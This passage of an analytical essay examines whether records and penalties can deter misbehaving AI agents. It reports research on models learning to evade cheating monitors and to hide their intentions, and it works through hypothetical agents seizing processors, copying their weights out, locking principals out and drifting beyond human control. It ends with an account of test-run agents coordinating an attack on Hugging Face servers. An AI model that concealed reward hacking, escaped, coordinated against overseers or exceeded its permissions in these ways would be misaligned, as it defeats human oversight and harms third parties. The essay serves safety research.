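An obvious way to do that is to penalise a model in training whenever a monitor detects cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used three tasks with loopholes: writing code, answering medical questions and writing biographies. They ran each version of the training ten times. With a simple penalty on the coding task, most runs still ended in cheating, because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

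The kind of mistakes a monitor made mattered more than the number. A real monitor's mistakes have a pattern, and training rewards a model for finding it. The researchers also simulated monitors that erred at random, which left the model no pattern to learn. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. With the 90 per cent version, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so Becker's condition held, and the penalty worked.

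Light, infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but were more likely to teach evasion, and under the harshest scheme, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Adding a second auditor may also help less than it seems, because in three runs the monitor used in training lost 43 per cent of its accuracy and three other AI judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 per cent.

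Wong and colleagues got much better results from a more careful design that included a stronger AI judge, a lower threshold for raising the alarm and easier problems. This design reduced misconduct on the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and eliminated it on the biography task. However, the researchers knew each loophole in advance, which developers usually do not.

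Larger models can learn concealment too. In experiments by Baker and colleagues in 2025, which Vaid summarises, a monitor read a model's written reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found concealment even when the penalty applied only to final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

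Such training could lower p without lowering the temptation. Reported misconduct would then fall, and anyone relying on the log alone would struggle to tell whether the agent had become more honest or better at hiding.

### Two models of enforcement

The calculations so far treat p as a number that the principals choose. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, instead let a second AI decide. A solver produces an answer, honestly or not, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver gains T (for temptation) by cheating and loses D if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns C for catching a cheat, pays F for accusing an honest solver and pays A for every audit. The two are in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing its behaviour alone, when

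audit rate = T/D
honesty rate = (C − A)/(C + F).

The penalty D does not appear in the second line. Suppose T is 1, D is 10, C is 10, A is 1 and F is 2. Then the auditor checks 10 per cent of answers and the solver is honest 75 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 5 per cent and leaves honesty at 75 per cent. A heavier penalty would make cheating unattractive at the old audit rate, but audits of an honest solver cost money and find nothing, so the auditor audits less often until cheating is worthwhile again. Paying the auditor more does increase honesty, which rises to 97 per cent if C rises to 100.

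This happens only if the auditor weighs the value of each audit. If the principals commit to having software read every entry, or a fixed random sample, p stays fixed and a heavier penalty deters as Becker said. The warning applies better to human reviewers who have read many clean logs, or to AI auditors trained with rewards for catching deviations. The basic model also assumes that an audit always reaches the right verdict and that the solver and auditor do not collude. Even if these assumptions hold, Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents that learn gradually need not settle at the equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards during training.

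They tested this on a coding model that could either submit a program or decline the task. Under adaptive training, the share of tasks on which it submitted wrong code fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent, while under fixed rewards it stayed near 60 per cent. On a separate benchmark, the adaptively trained model submitted wrong code on 57 per cent of tasks, against 84 per cent for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also declined more tasks and solved fewer overall. The main comparison used one training run per method. Coding is also unusually easy to audit because running a program against tests shows whether it works, and safety research seldom has such a clear check.

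Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, looks at the timing of reviews. The principal reviews a log in blocks of n tasks and restricts the agent if any task in the block produces a warning signal. A restriction costs the agent L, and the agent discounts each period of delay by a factor δ. For one kind of deviation, Liu's condition for deterrence is

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L.

The term in brackets is the chance of at least one warning, which grows with the length of the block. But a longer block delays the penalty, which shrinks δⁿ. With δ at 0.95, reviewing after every task deters deviations that gain up to 0.38L. Reviewing in blocks of five tasks raises this limit to 0.71L, the maximum, and blocks of twenty lower it to about 0.36L.

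The condition leaves out what happens to an honest agent. In Liu's example, honest work produces either of the two possible signals half the time, so a block of five tasks gives an honest agent a 97 per cent chance of restriction. The deviating agent's chance is 92 per cent. An agent that expects to lose its access anyway gains nothing by behaving well, and here it would be slightly safer misbehaving. Liu took the probabilities from a mathematical counterexample, not from a real monitor, but the omission matters for any monitor that raises false alarms. What deters is the difference that misconduct makes to the chance of a penalty:

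g ≤ δⁿ × (chance of restriction if deviating − chance if honest) × L.

If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per task and Liu's 40 per cent chance of giving a warning when the agent deviates, blocks of four or five tasks would still deter gains of up to about 0.68L. Liu also assumes that the signals from different tasks are independent. If the same trick fools the monitor every time, five tasks provide no more evidence than one, and waiting for the fifth only delays the review.

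## Slow drift of AI-run organisations

Each of the purchasing agent's thefts breaks a rule, so an auditor who understands the entry knows something is wrong. But an organisation run by AI agents can also drift, gradually moving away from human direction and what its principals want, without any single decisive act and even if everyone keeps to the rules.

### Six years of approved decisions

A hypothetical city procurement office buys supplies for hospitals and schools. The city wants reliable goods at a fair price and a chance for local firms to win contracts. In the first year, the office has 40 buyers. AI agents write the tenders and rank the bids, and a human officer approves every award. The office judges the agents on cost per order and days to completion because both are easy to count.

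In the second year, the agents point out that visits to suppliers changed the result of only one tender in 80, and the director agrees to end the visits. In the third year, they ask bidders to use a format that software can compare. This saves four days per tender, and small firms without the right software gradually stop bidding. The agents also rewrite the specification for surgical gloves around measurements that suppliers can report automatically. By the fourth year, officers face 300 approvals a day and sign them in batches. Experienced buyers retire, and the office doesn't replace them because orders are going out on time. In the fifth year, the agents recommend longer contracts for the suppliers with the best delivery data, mostly large firms with their own AI agents.

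By the sixth year, five suppliers receive most of the money. None of the four remaining officers has ever run a tender without the agents. Nurses complain that the gloves tear, but the gloves meet a specification that a human approved. The log contains every proposal, the reasons for it and a signature. Most of the reasons were good. Yet the director would probably have refused if someone had proposed this arrangement in the first year.

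*Who Can Say No?* (2026) attributes this drift partly to agents that store their instructions but not the purpose behind them, and that keep running after the people who set them up have moved on. In a survey it cites, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a set way of shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

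### From one office to a whole society

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that a similar process could end in catastrophe. Machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure quickly, so it is better at reducing reported crime than actual crime. When a measure goes wrong people can correct it, and for a while this works. But as the systems become more complex, machine learning takes over the corrections too, and again works towards measurable targets. Police forces might end up suppressing complaints, and investors might own profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they influence the world.

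People would be getting richer for some time, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts everyone would agree at any one moment that something was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Safeguards that force every big change into small steps over thousands of days would not be enough. As Christiano acknowledges in his later work on low-stakes settings, such a world could still deteriorate through a thousand tiny changes that humans cannot understand. The procurement office is an easier case because its officers could have understood each proposal, although they failed to work out their combined effect.

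Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, make decisions and create. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even without bad measures or AI systems that seek power. A state that does not depend on its citizens' labour, for instance, has less reason to look after them. The losses also reinforce each other, since people with less economic influence find it harder to defend their political influence.

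Competition discourages anyone from stopping the drift. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models how pressure to be efficient moves decisions to whichever part of a system makes them most efficiently, until human oversight is only a formality. It argues that layered limits on which decisions can move would prevent this, even if nobody can predict exactly what the AI systems will do.

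### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), finds this scenario unconvincing unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what people intend. He argues that if human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and states can tax whatever AI systems earn. Most people might lose power, but not the few who control governments and AI companies. Davidson guesses that a loss of power by all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

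Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. The procurement agents are aligned in the ordinary sense, because they do what their principals ask for and approve, and the office drifts anyway. It would not drift if the agents served the city's considered long-term interests, but such agents are much harder to build.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different objection that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political resistance and social conflict. In the example, the nurses and the people at the excluded local firms have reasons to object, and they can vote. Jedlička therefore expects such trends to branch, reverse or break off suddenly.

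These are good reasons to doubt that drift would continue unchecked until it disempowered everyone. They are less reassuring about a single ministry or army, where few outsiders can see what is changing. Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, with AI's help. That is the best argument for relying on records here, but it depends on someone noticing the problem and wanting to fix it.

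### Time to react, but nobody to punish

Slow drift seems to pass the timing test. The city has years of entries to read and could replace its agents at any point in the first few years, so the final-period objection does not apply at first. But deterrence also requires that a reader can recognise a deviation and that whoever chose it can be penalised.

An auditor who checks the procurement log entry by entry will pass every entry. There is also no obvious culprit, because ending the visits, changing the format and lengthening the contracts did harm only in combination, and different agents may have proposed them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that among many interacting agents, the chain of responsibility may have no unique or logical end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and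 designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour. If no agent chose what the office had become by its sixth year, the threat of a penalty could not have deterred that choice, and punishing the agent that saved four days per tender would only teach it not to save time.

An agent might, however, want the sixth-year office and steer towards it through proposals it knows the director will approve. Becker's condition then applies, but each step looks the same as an honest one, so the chance of detection is tiny unless the agent's messages or reasoning reveal the plan.

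The standard of comparison can also move. Suppose auditors investigate whenever the quality of supplies falls more than 5 per cent below the previous year's level. If quality falls by 4 per cent every year, it will be a third lower after ten years without a single investigation. If the auditors compared each year with the first instead, they would investigate after the second fall.

People's standards can drift in the same way. Davidson is sceptical of gradual disempowerment, but sketched a version of it and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, people who gain from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They care less about what happens in 20 years, prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. By the time someone reads the record, they may approve of what it shows.

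Some principals would rather not look for problems, and a procurement director whose costs fall every year has little reason to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found something similar among individuals. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the users, who were best placed to complain, approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average.

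Formal procedures may not help. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that official channels for objections can give institutions the legitimacy to delegate even more. Institutions could use a signed log in the same way, citing it as proof of human control even though it proves only that somebody signed it.

Records may deter the humans better than the agents. *Who Can Say No?* recommends recording who acted on an AI system's output, who could have overruled it and what happened next. Officers who know that their names will stay on file have a reason to read before they sign. Kolt doubts whether penalties matter to AI agents, but that doubt does not apply to officers with careers to protect. A reviewer still needs a standard for judging whether an approval was wrong, and consistency with the previous year is not an adequate one when an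 organisation drifts slowly.

### How dependence creates a final period

Drift can eventually bring the final-period problem back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but still be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

In the first year, the city could replace its agents for half a million dollars, mostly in overtime for the 40 buyers. Suppose that this cost doubles every year as the buyers leave, and that the agents begin corruptly favouring one supplier, which would cost the city 3 million dollars if it did nothing. Replacing the agents is worthwhile in the first three years, when it costs at most 2 million. In the fourth year it costs 4 million, and the city does better to put up with the corruption. The law has not changed, and anyone at the office can still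 switch the agents off, but the threat to do so is no longer credible, for the same reason that the chain store's threat of a price war was not.

An agent with long-term goals could work this out and behave perfectly until the fourth year. Its record up to then would look like an honest agent's. Christiano describes the same change on a larger scale in the second part of *What failure looks like*. AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful at first, then stop behaving as intended once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together. This need not involve violence. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and that their means of responding depend on the same systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the small losses of control leading up to this may go unnoticed until humans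 have ceded their authority.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls such a condition a state of vulnerability: AI systems have, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control once misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. The paper leaves gradual disempowerment out of its classification because it is so uncertain, but drift is one way to reach the state it describes. The greatest danger of drift may therefore be indirect, because drift removes the penalties that would otherwise deter an agent from something worse.

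This final period approaches slowly, unlike the systems agent's lockout, and principals can postpone it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. If these keep the city's replacement cost at 1 million dollars, the threat stays credible every year.

### Two models of declining control

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skill that makes replacement expensive. Let H be human skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of work that people delegate. Skill changes at the rate

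dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the second represents forgetting. α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε, equal to 0.01, allows slow relearning when no skill is left. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds human skill, and it grows faster when other people are delegating too.

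In the simulations, skill stays above 0.8 as long as K is below 0.8. It drops to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. When people have to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, they keep 92 per cent more skill than in the baseline simulation.

The position of this cliff is uncertain. Park and colleagues assume that people delegate more whenever the AI is better and, in the standard version of their model, that AI can do about 70 per cent of the work. They set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observation, such as a 21 per cent fall in endoscopists' detection of growths called adenomas after 12 weeks with AI assistance. They measure K by scores on exams and coding tests. GPT-4 had already passed 0.85 by that measure in March 2023, so either the collapse has begun or test scores are a poor guide to K.

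They also call the collapse nearly irreversible, with a recovery time of about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But in their equation, skill climbs from nothing to one half in about 4.6/α if people stop delegating completely (D = 0). That could still be long if people learn slowly, but much of the irreversibility comes from people continuing to delegate because the AI is still better. The city is in this position if it cannot do without its agents for long enough to train new buyers.

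EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has modelled control over the AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. The model divides these systems' work into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Uncooperative work escapes or resists oversight and tends to make successor systems uncooperative too. At the start, 5 per cent of the work is uncooperative and monitors detect half of it. Cooperative developers produce some uncooperative work by accident, while monitoring and ways of evading it both improve.

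There is no single moment of handover in this scenario. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share below 10 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems. EleutherAI says that this is not true today but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour does, the share ends at around 1.5 per cent. The model also keeps policy fixed, so nobody reacts as the problem grows, an omission close to the one Jedlička criticises. The 25 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about where control is heading. The model is more useful for showing how people can draw wrong conclusions from a record.

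### Comparing the record with a fixed baseline

The rate of misbehaviour that monitors report is the true rate multiplied by the fraction they detect. If 5 per cent of work is uncooperative and monitors detect half, they report 2.5 per cent. If the true rate doubles to 10 per cent while the fraction they detect falls to a quarter, they still report 2.5 per cent.

In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 per cent of futures end well. When AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do, the reported rate is no higher than today's in some futures, and 60 per cent of these end well. In the rest it is higher, and 29 per cent end well. A high rate is therefore a reason for alarm, but a low one proves little, because every good future has a bad counterpart whose reported rate stays within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

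Developers get better evidence when they change only the model or only the audit. They can run the same old audit on each new model, and run new audits on old models. If an audit designed in 2028 finds misbehaviour in 4 per cent of a 2026 model's runs, and the original audit found 2.5 per cent, the original missed at least three-eighths of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI reports that newer audits have found more misbehaviour in Anthropic's older models. To repeat such tests, developers must preserve the old models, the audit tools and a representative sample of the work, including its context. That context is difficult to preserve when agents search the web, because web pages change.

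The procurement office would need to write down its aims before it delegates and keep a sample of first-year tenders with all their documents. Each year it could give the current agents those same tenders and compare their choices with the original buyers'. If the tenders varied, the office would struggle to tell whether different choices came from the agents or from the tenders. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when they found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the AI had changed or different people were sending feedback.

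Old tenders cannot cover new kinds of purchase, so experienced buyers should also decide a random sample of current ones without seeing the agents' choices. The buyers would have to judge about 690 tenders in each of two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in agreement with the agents from 90 to 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They can do this only if they still know how to run a tender, so regular practice without AI would preserve the city's ability to judge its agents as well as to replace them.

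Christiano's argument about measures also applies to the baseline. If the office rewards its agents for agreeing with the buyers, the agents may learn to satisfy the buyers rather than the hospitals. The city should keep some comparisons out of the agents' targets and check results directly, for example by counting torn gloves.

A departure from the baseline may also be an improvement. Ending the supplier visits might have been sensible, and a comparison with the first year cannot show whether it was. Someone has to decide which changes the city wants, preferably someone whose budget does not benefit from them. Under the costs assumed earlier, the city has until the end of the third year to decide. After that, even a correct decision against the agents would be too expensive to carry out.

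## Partial defections that leave the defector exposed

Some AI agents may break openly with their principals while the principals can still respond. Such a partial defection leaves the agent exposed, because the principals can still find it afterwards (reach) and take away something it values (hold). These are two of the conditions for deterrence. Obtaining a clear record is seldom difficult, since a seizure of computers or an attempted escape is much easier to recognise than a padded invoice. Deterrence depends more on how much the agent has left to lose and how it weighs that against a chance of winning.

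### Who is exposed?

Suppose the firm's systems agent assigns itself 500 processors under the name of a project that does not exist. The firm can trace the job, stop it and revoke the agent's permissions. The agent is therefore exposed if it wants the processors for a year's work. But if it wants them only for one weekend's calculation and cares about nothing afterwards, the firm will discover the job on Monday, too late to take away anything the agent values.

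A failed escape can also leave the agent exposed. Suppose the agent tries to copy its weights to a rented server, and the firm blocks the transfer halfway. The partial copy cannot run, so the only working agent is still on the firm's machines, where the firm can punish it. But if one complete copy gets out before the firm intervenes, the firm can punish only the original. An agent that doesn't mind which copy pursues its goal has then lost very little.

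Suppose ten agents plan to lock the firm out on Friday, and one of them starts on Tuesday. The firm revokes that agent's passwords within the hour and reads its messages, which name the other nine. If all ten foresee this, each has a strong reason to wait for Friday. Deterring the early move then only postpones the attack and deprives the firm of a warning. The delay helps only if the firm uses it to improve its defences.

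### What a gamble is worth

An exposed agent that rebels and fails loses what it has. Suppose that success would bring it everything, that failure would leave it nothing and that the odds are even. An agent that values resources linearly, so that each unit is worth as much to it as the last, rates this gamble as highly as a certain half of everything. If its utility is instead the square root of the share it holds, the gamble is worth

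0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5,

and a certain quarter is worth the same, because √0.25 = 0.5. Both agents face the same penalty at the same odds, but it takes twice as much to keep the linear one loyal.

Even a quarter of everything is far more than any firm could offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to be much more cautious, with a utility function close to

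u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets the strength of its caution. Utility can never exceed 1. With α at 0.01, owning the universe is hardly better than owning 1,000 dollars. Suppose such an AI sees a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion, and a 51 per cent chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate once the offer reaches about 394 dollars. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

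This result depends mostly on the ceiling on utility. With the same doubts about being paid, the square-root agent would want about 96 per cent of everything, and the linear agent about 98 per cent. Ordinary risk aversion is therefore a weak safeguard when an AI distrusts its principals.

Developers would not need to set α exactly. An AI 10,000 times less cautious would cost 3.94 million dollars, or about 1,000 dollars a day, and its work might well be worth that much. An AI that is too cautious might instead commit small thefts that are likely to succeed. If the AI in the example were offered a 99 per cent chance of stealing 10 dollars instead of the 51 per cent chance of 394, it would still cooperate, but with α above about 0.07 it would steal. Too much caution is probably still the better error, because small thefts leave the agent exposed again and again.

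### Can developers rely on cautious AIs?

Developers can train an AI on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of $100,000, but they cannot safely test it on a real chance to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This result is encouraging, but nobody could have offered the models those stakes for real.

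An AI that already has large ambitions might also act cautiously in training and then take risks once deployed. Forethought answers that AIs may learn caution quickly, so training could instil it before an AI understands enough to fake it. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from just 32 examples. This is a reason to start such training early, but it gives little evidence about an AI whose ambitions appear later.

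Caution can be dangerous, depending on what the AI wants. A very cautious AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore advises developers not to combine this degree of caution with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

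A modest payment also cannot satisfy some goals. An agent that needs 10,000 processors to achieve anything it cares about gains nothing from a guaranteed ten. Even the most cautious AI in Forethought's scheme will rebel if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive, as a very powerful AI might. Training for caution looks worth trying as an extra safeguard, but principals could not safely assume that an exposed agent has cautious preferences.

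### When the smallest offence brings the largest penalty

A heavier penalty can make the problem worse, even though it gives every agent more to lose. Stigler (1974) explained why in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000. To discourage the larger theft, the law needs marginal deterrence, the extra penalty an offender expects for doing something worse.

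Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence shows the same thing. If the probability of conviction, p, and the fine, f, stay fixed, expected utility always rises with the gain, Y. A fixed penalty can deter people from offending, but it gives those who offend anyway a reason to seek larger gains. Stigler concluded that the expected penalty has to grow at least as fast as the gain. A state can achieve this by punishing serious offenders more harshly or pursuing them more persistently.

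Suppose a firm shuts down every agent it catches. Staying in service is worth 19 to the systems agent, as in the earlier calculation. An attempted lockout has a 5 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 100, and a failed attempt ends in shutdown. While the agent has a clean record, it leaves the firm alone, because staying in service is worth more than the attempt's expected value of 5.

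The agent then takes the 500 processors and expects auditors to trace them with a probability of 90 per cent. If the penalty is shutdown, stopping now is worth only 1.9, so the agent does better by attempting the lockout, which is worth 5. If the penalty is instead the loss of a third of its future work, stopping is worth 13.3, and the agent stops. The milder penalty prevents the lockout because it leaves the agent enough future work to make stopping worthwhile.

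Better logs make this problem worse. If the auditors were certain to trace the processors, an agent would gain nothing by stopping under the shutdown policy. Most agents would also have some misconduct on record, since even the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests would probably cheat at least once in 300 similar tasks. An agent that knew its own history, and knew that auditors' tools keep improving, could reasonably expect to be shut down eventually.

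Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied authorities who monitor acts of every size at the same rate but can vary the punishment, which is very similar to having a complete log. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A firm could apply this by correcting but not penalising an agent that skips a test, and keeping its heaviest penalties for attempts to disable oversight.

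The firm still has a good reason to shut down a thieving agent that runs its computers, because leaving it in place is dangerous. The firm can avoid provoking an escalation by giving the agent no warning, but this requires sending alerts where the agent cannot read them, which is awkward if the agent administers the alert system. Secrecy also doesn't help if the agent already expects to be found out. For that case, the firm could promise in advance to suspend offenders and keep their weights rather than delete them, with better terms for any that stop and confess. The agent would lose its position at once, but would still have a reason not to make things worse.

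### Giving AIs something to lose

An AI with a clean record may have nothing to lose either. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that companies routinely replace software that serves them imperfectly. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will prefer a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent. An AI that expects to be switched off however it behaves has no reason to fear being switched off as a punishment.

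"AI Rights for Human Safety" models conflict between humans and AIs as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. For AIs, it means permanently removing human power. Each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does.

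In the model, a legal right not to be deleted solves this only under some assumptions. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of their 5,000 to make obeying better for the AIs than fighting, and keep more than 3,000 for the arrangement to be worthwhile for them. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both conditions.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Trade creates new value, whereas a right not to be deleted mostly transfers it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to each side than the 5,000 from a successful attack. These rights would also allow the graded penalties that marginal deterrence requires. A court could fine an AI for a small offence and bar it from a whole line of business for a serious one.

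The numbers depend heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally mean more trades are needed before cooperation becomes the better choice. But if an agent values each trade at 95 per cent of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 60. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the agent would have to value each trade at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. Trade could still prevent war if each exchange were worth much more, or if war destroyed most of what the winner hoped to gain. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be the only one trading.

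A more limited proposal needs no general change in the law. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris suggest paying misaligned AIs that are not yet strong enough to take over. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An early schemer, with less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, has poor alternatives to a deal, because its developer will soon replace it and its successor may have different goals and no reason to repay its help.

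Such an AI might accept payment for revealing its misalignment, pointing out security holes or ending its sabotage of safety research. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal.

Those checks would require stored records of what the AI did, so logs can support rewards as well as penalties. Even if nobody understands the logs today, an AI that expects auditors to interpret them correctly in ten years has a reason to behave now, if it cares about a reward that far away and expects humans to still be in charge.

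### Do promises survive the last round?

Humans and AIs could also sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court would be left to enforce it after a takeover. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small contracts that courts can enforce, and on the value of future trade. They acknowledge that this works only if trade has no known end date. If both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to offer after a certain date, backward induction could undermine cooperation from the start.

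They reply that trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs surpass humans at every task. An AI that is a thousand times better than people at research and twice as good at maintaining computers gains by leaving the maintenance to them. This argument weakens if feeding and housing the humans uses energy that the AI values more than their work. The prospect of trade also does not restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses.

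Trade might even help an AI reach that point, by letting it buy computers and influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Because a violation might cause no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it helped the AI escape control.

A developer's promise to pay a schemer also has a last-round problem. Once the schemer has revealed the security holes, the developer has little to gain from paying except a reputation with later AIs. If there will be no later AIs, that motive disappears, just as the chain store has no reason to fight in the twentieth and last town. A foundation with a legal duty to pay can help, because payment then doesn't depend on the developer's motives at the time. Small sums also help, because an AI can more easily believe a promise of 394 dollars than a promise of a quarter of the universe.

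Convincing the AI that an offer is real may still be difficult, because developers control nearly everything it reads, and they or their customers may have made it fake offers before. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Pan, 2026) adds that a company has no authority to promise away part of humanity's future. Deals may also be useful only briefly. Developers have no need to make a deal with an AI they can fully control, and its successor may already be too powerful to accept one.

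Pan favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. An AI can show evidence of misalignment and be paid the same day, but people can usually confirm only later that it kept a promise never to attempt a takeover. Deals therefore look more useful for exposing a dangerous AI before it gains power than for restraining one that already has it.

### The moral objection to threats

Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, a developer that threatens an AI has created a being, tried to shape what it wants, given it no way to leave and promised to impose a loss on it if it disobeys. Most people think human offenders should be punished humanely, proportionately and with regard for their circumstances, even where cruelty would deter more. Anyone who accepts those limits for people would need a reason to abandon them for AIs.

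Threats may also be unwise. To make a threat credible, a developer has to commit to harming an AI even if the harm would by then serve no other purpose. If powerful agents treat one another this way, some threats will fail and someone will carry them out, perhaps against humans. An AI might also decide to ignore all threats, reasoning that giving in invites more. The developer would then have to back down or inflict a harm that deters nobody.

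This objection applies most strongly to harm inflicted purely to deter. It applies less to taking back stolen processors, which protects the firm whether or not it deters other agents, or to ending a wage, which is a benefit the firm chose to offer. But for an AI that can run only on its developer's computers, withdrawing a benefit may amount to ending its existence.

Rewards do not completely avoid the moral problem. *Risk-Averse AIs* treats the possibility that AIs have moral status as a reason to pay them more than safety requires. Pan suggests that if an AI's wants take almost no resources to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy them only in return for good behaviour. A developer that satisfied them unconditionally would treat the AI better but have less to take away if it defected.

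## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test

When the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could still have stopped, retrained or deleted them, and their runs left detailed records. Deterrence by records therefore had a better chance of working than it would have against a takeover, but it didn't prevent the attack.

### From a message board to an attack

On 7 July OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove it has succeeded, an agent must use its one assigned flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research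 model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task realised that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents handed out assignments, vetoed one another's plans and eventually signed important messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

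On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined in, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

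The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the investigators could see

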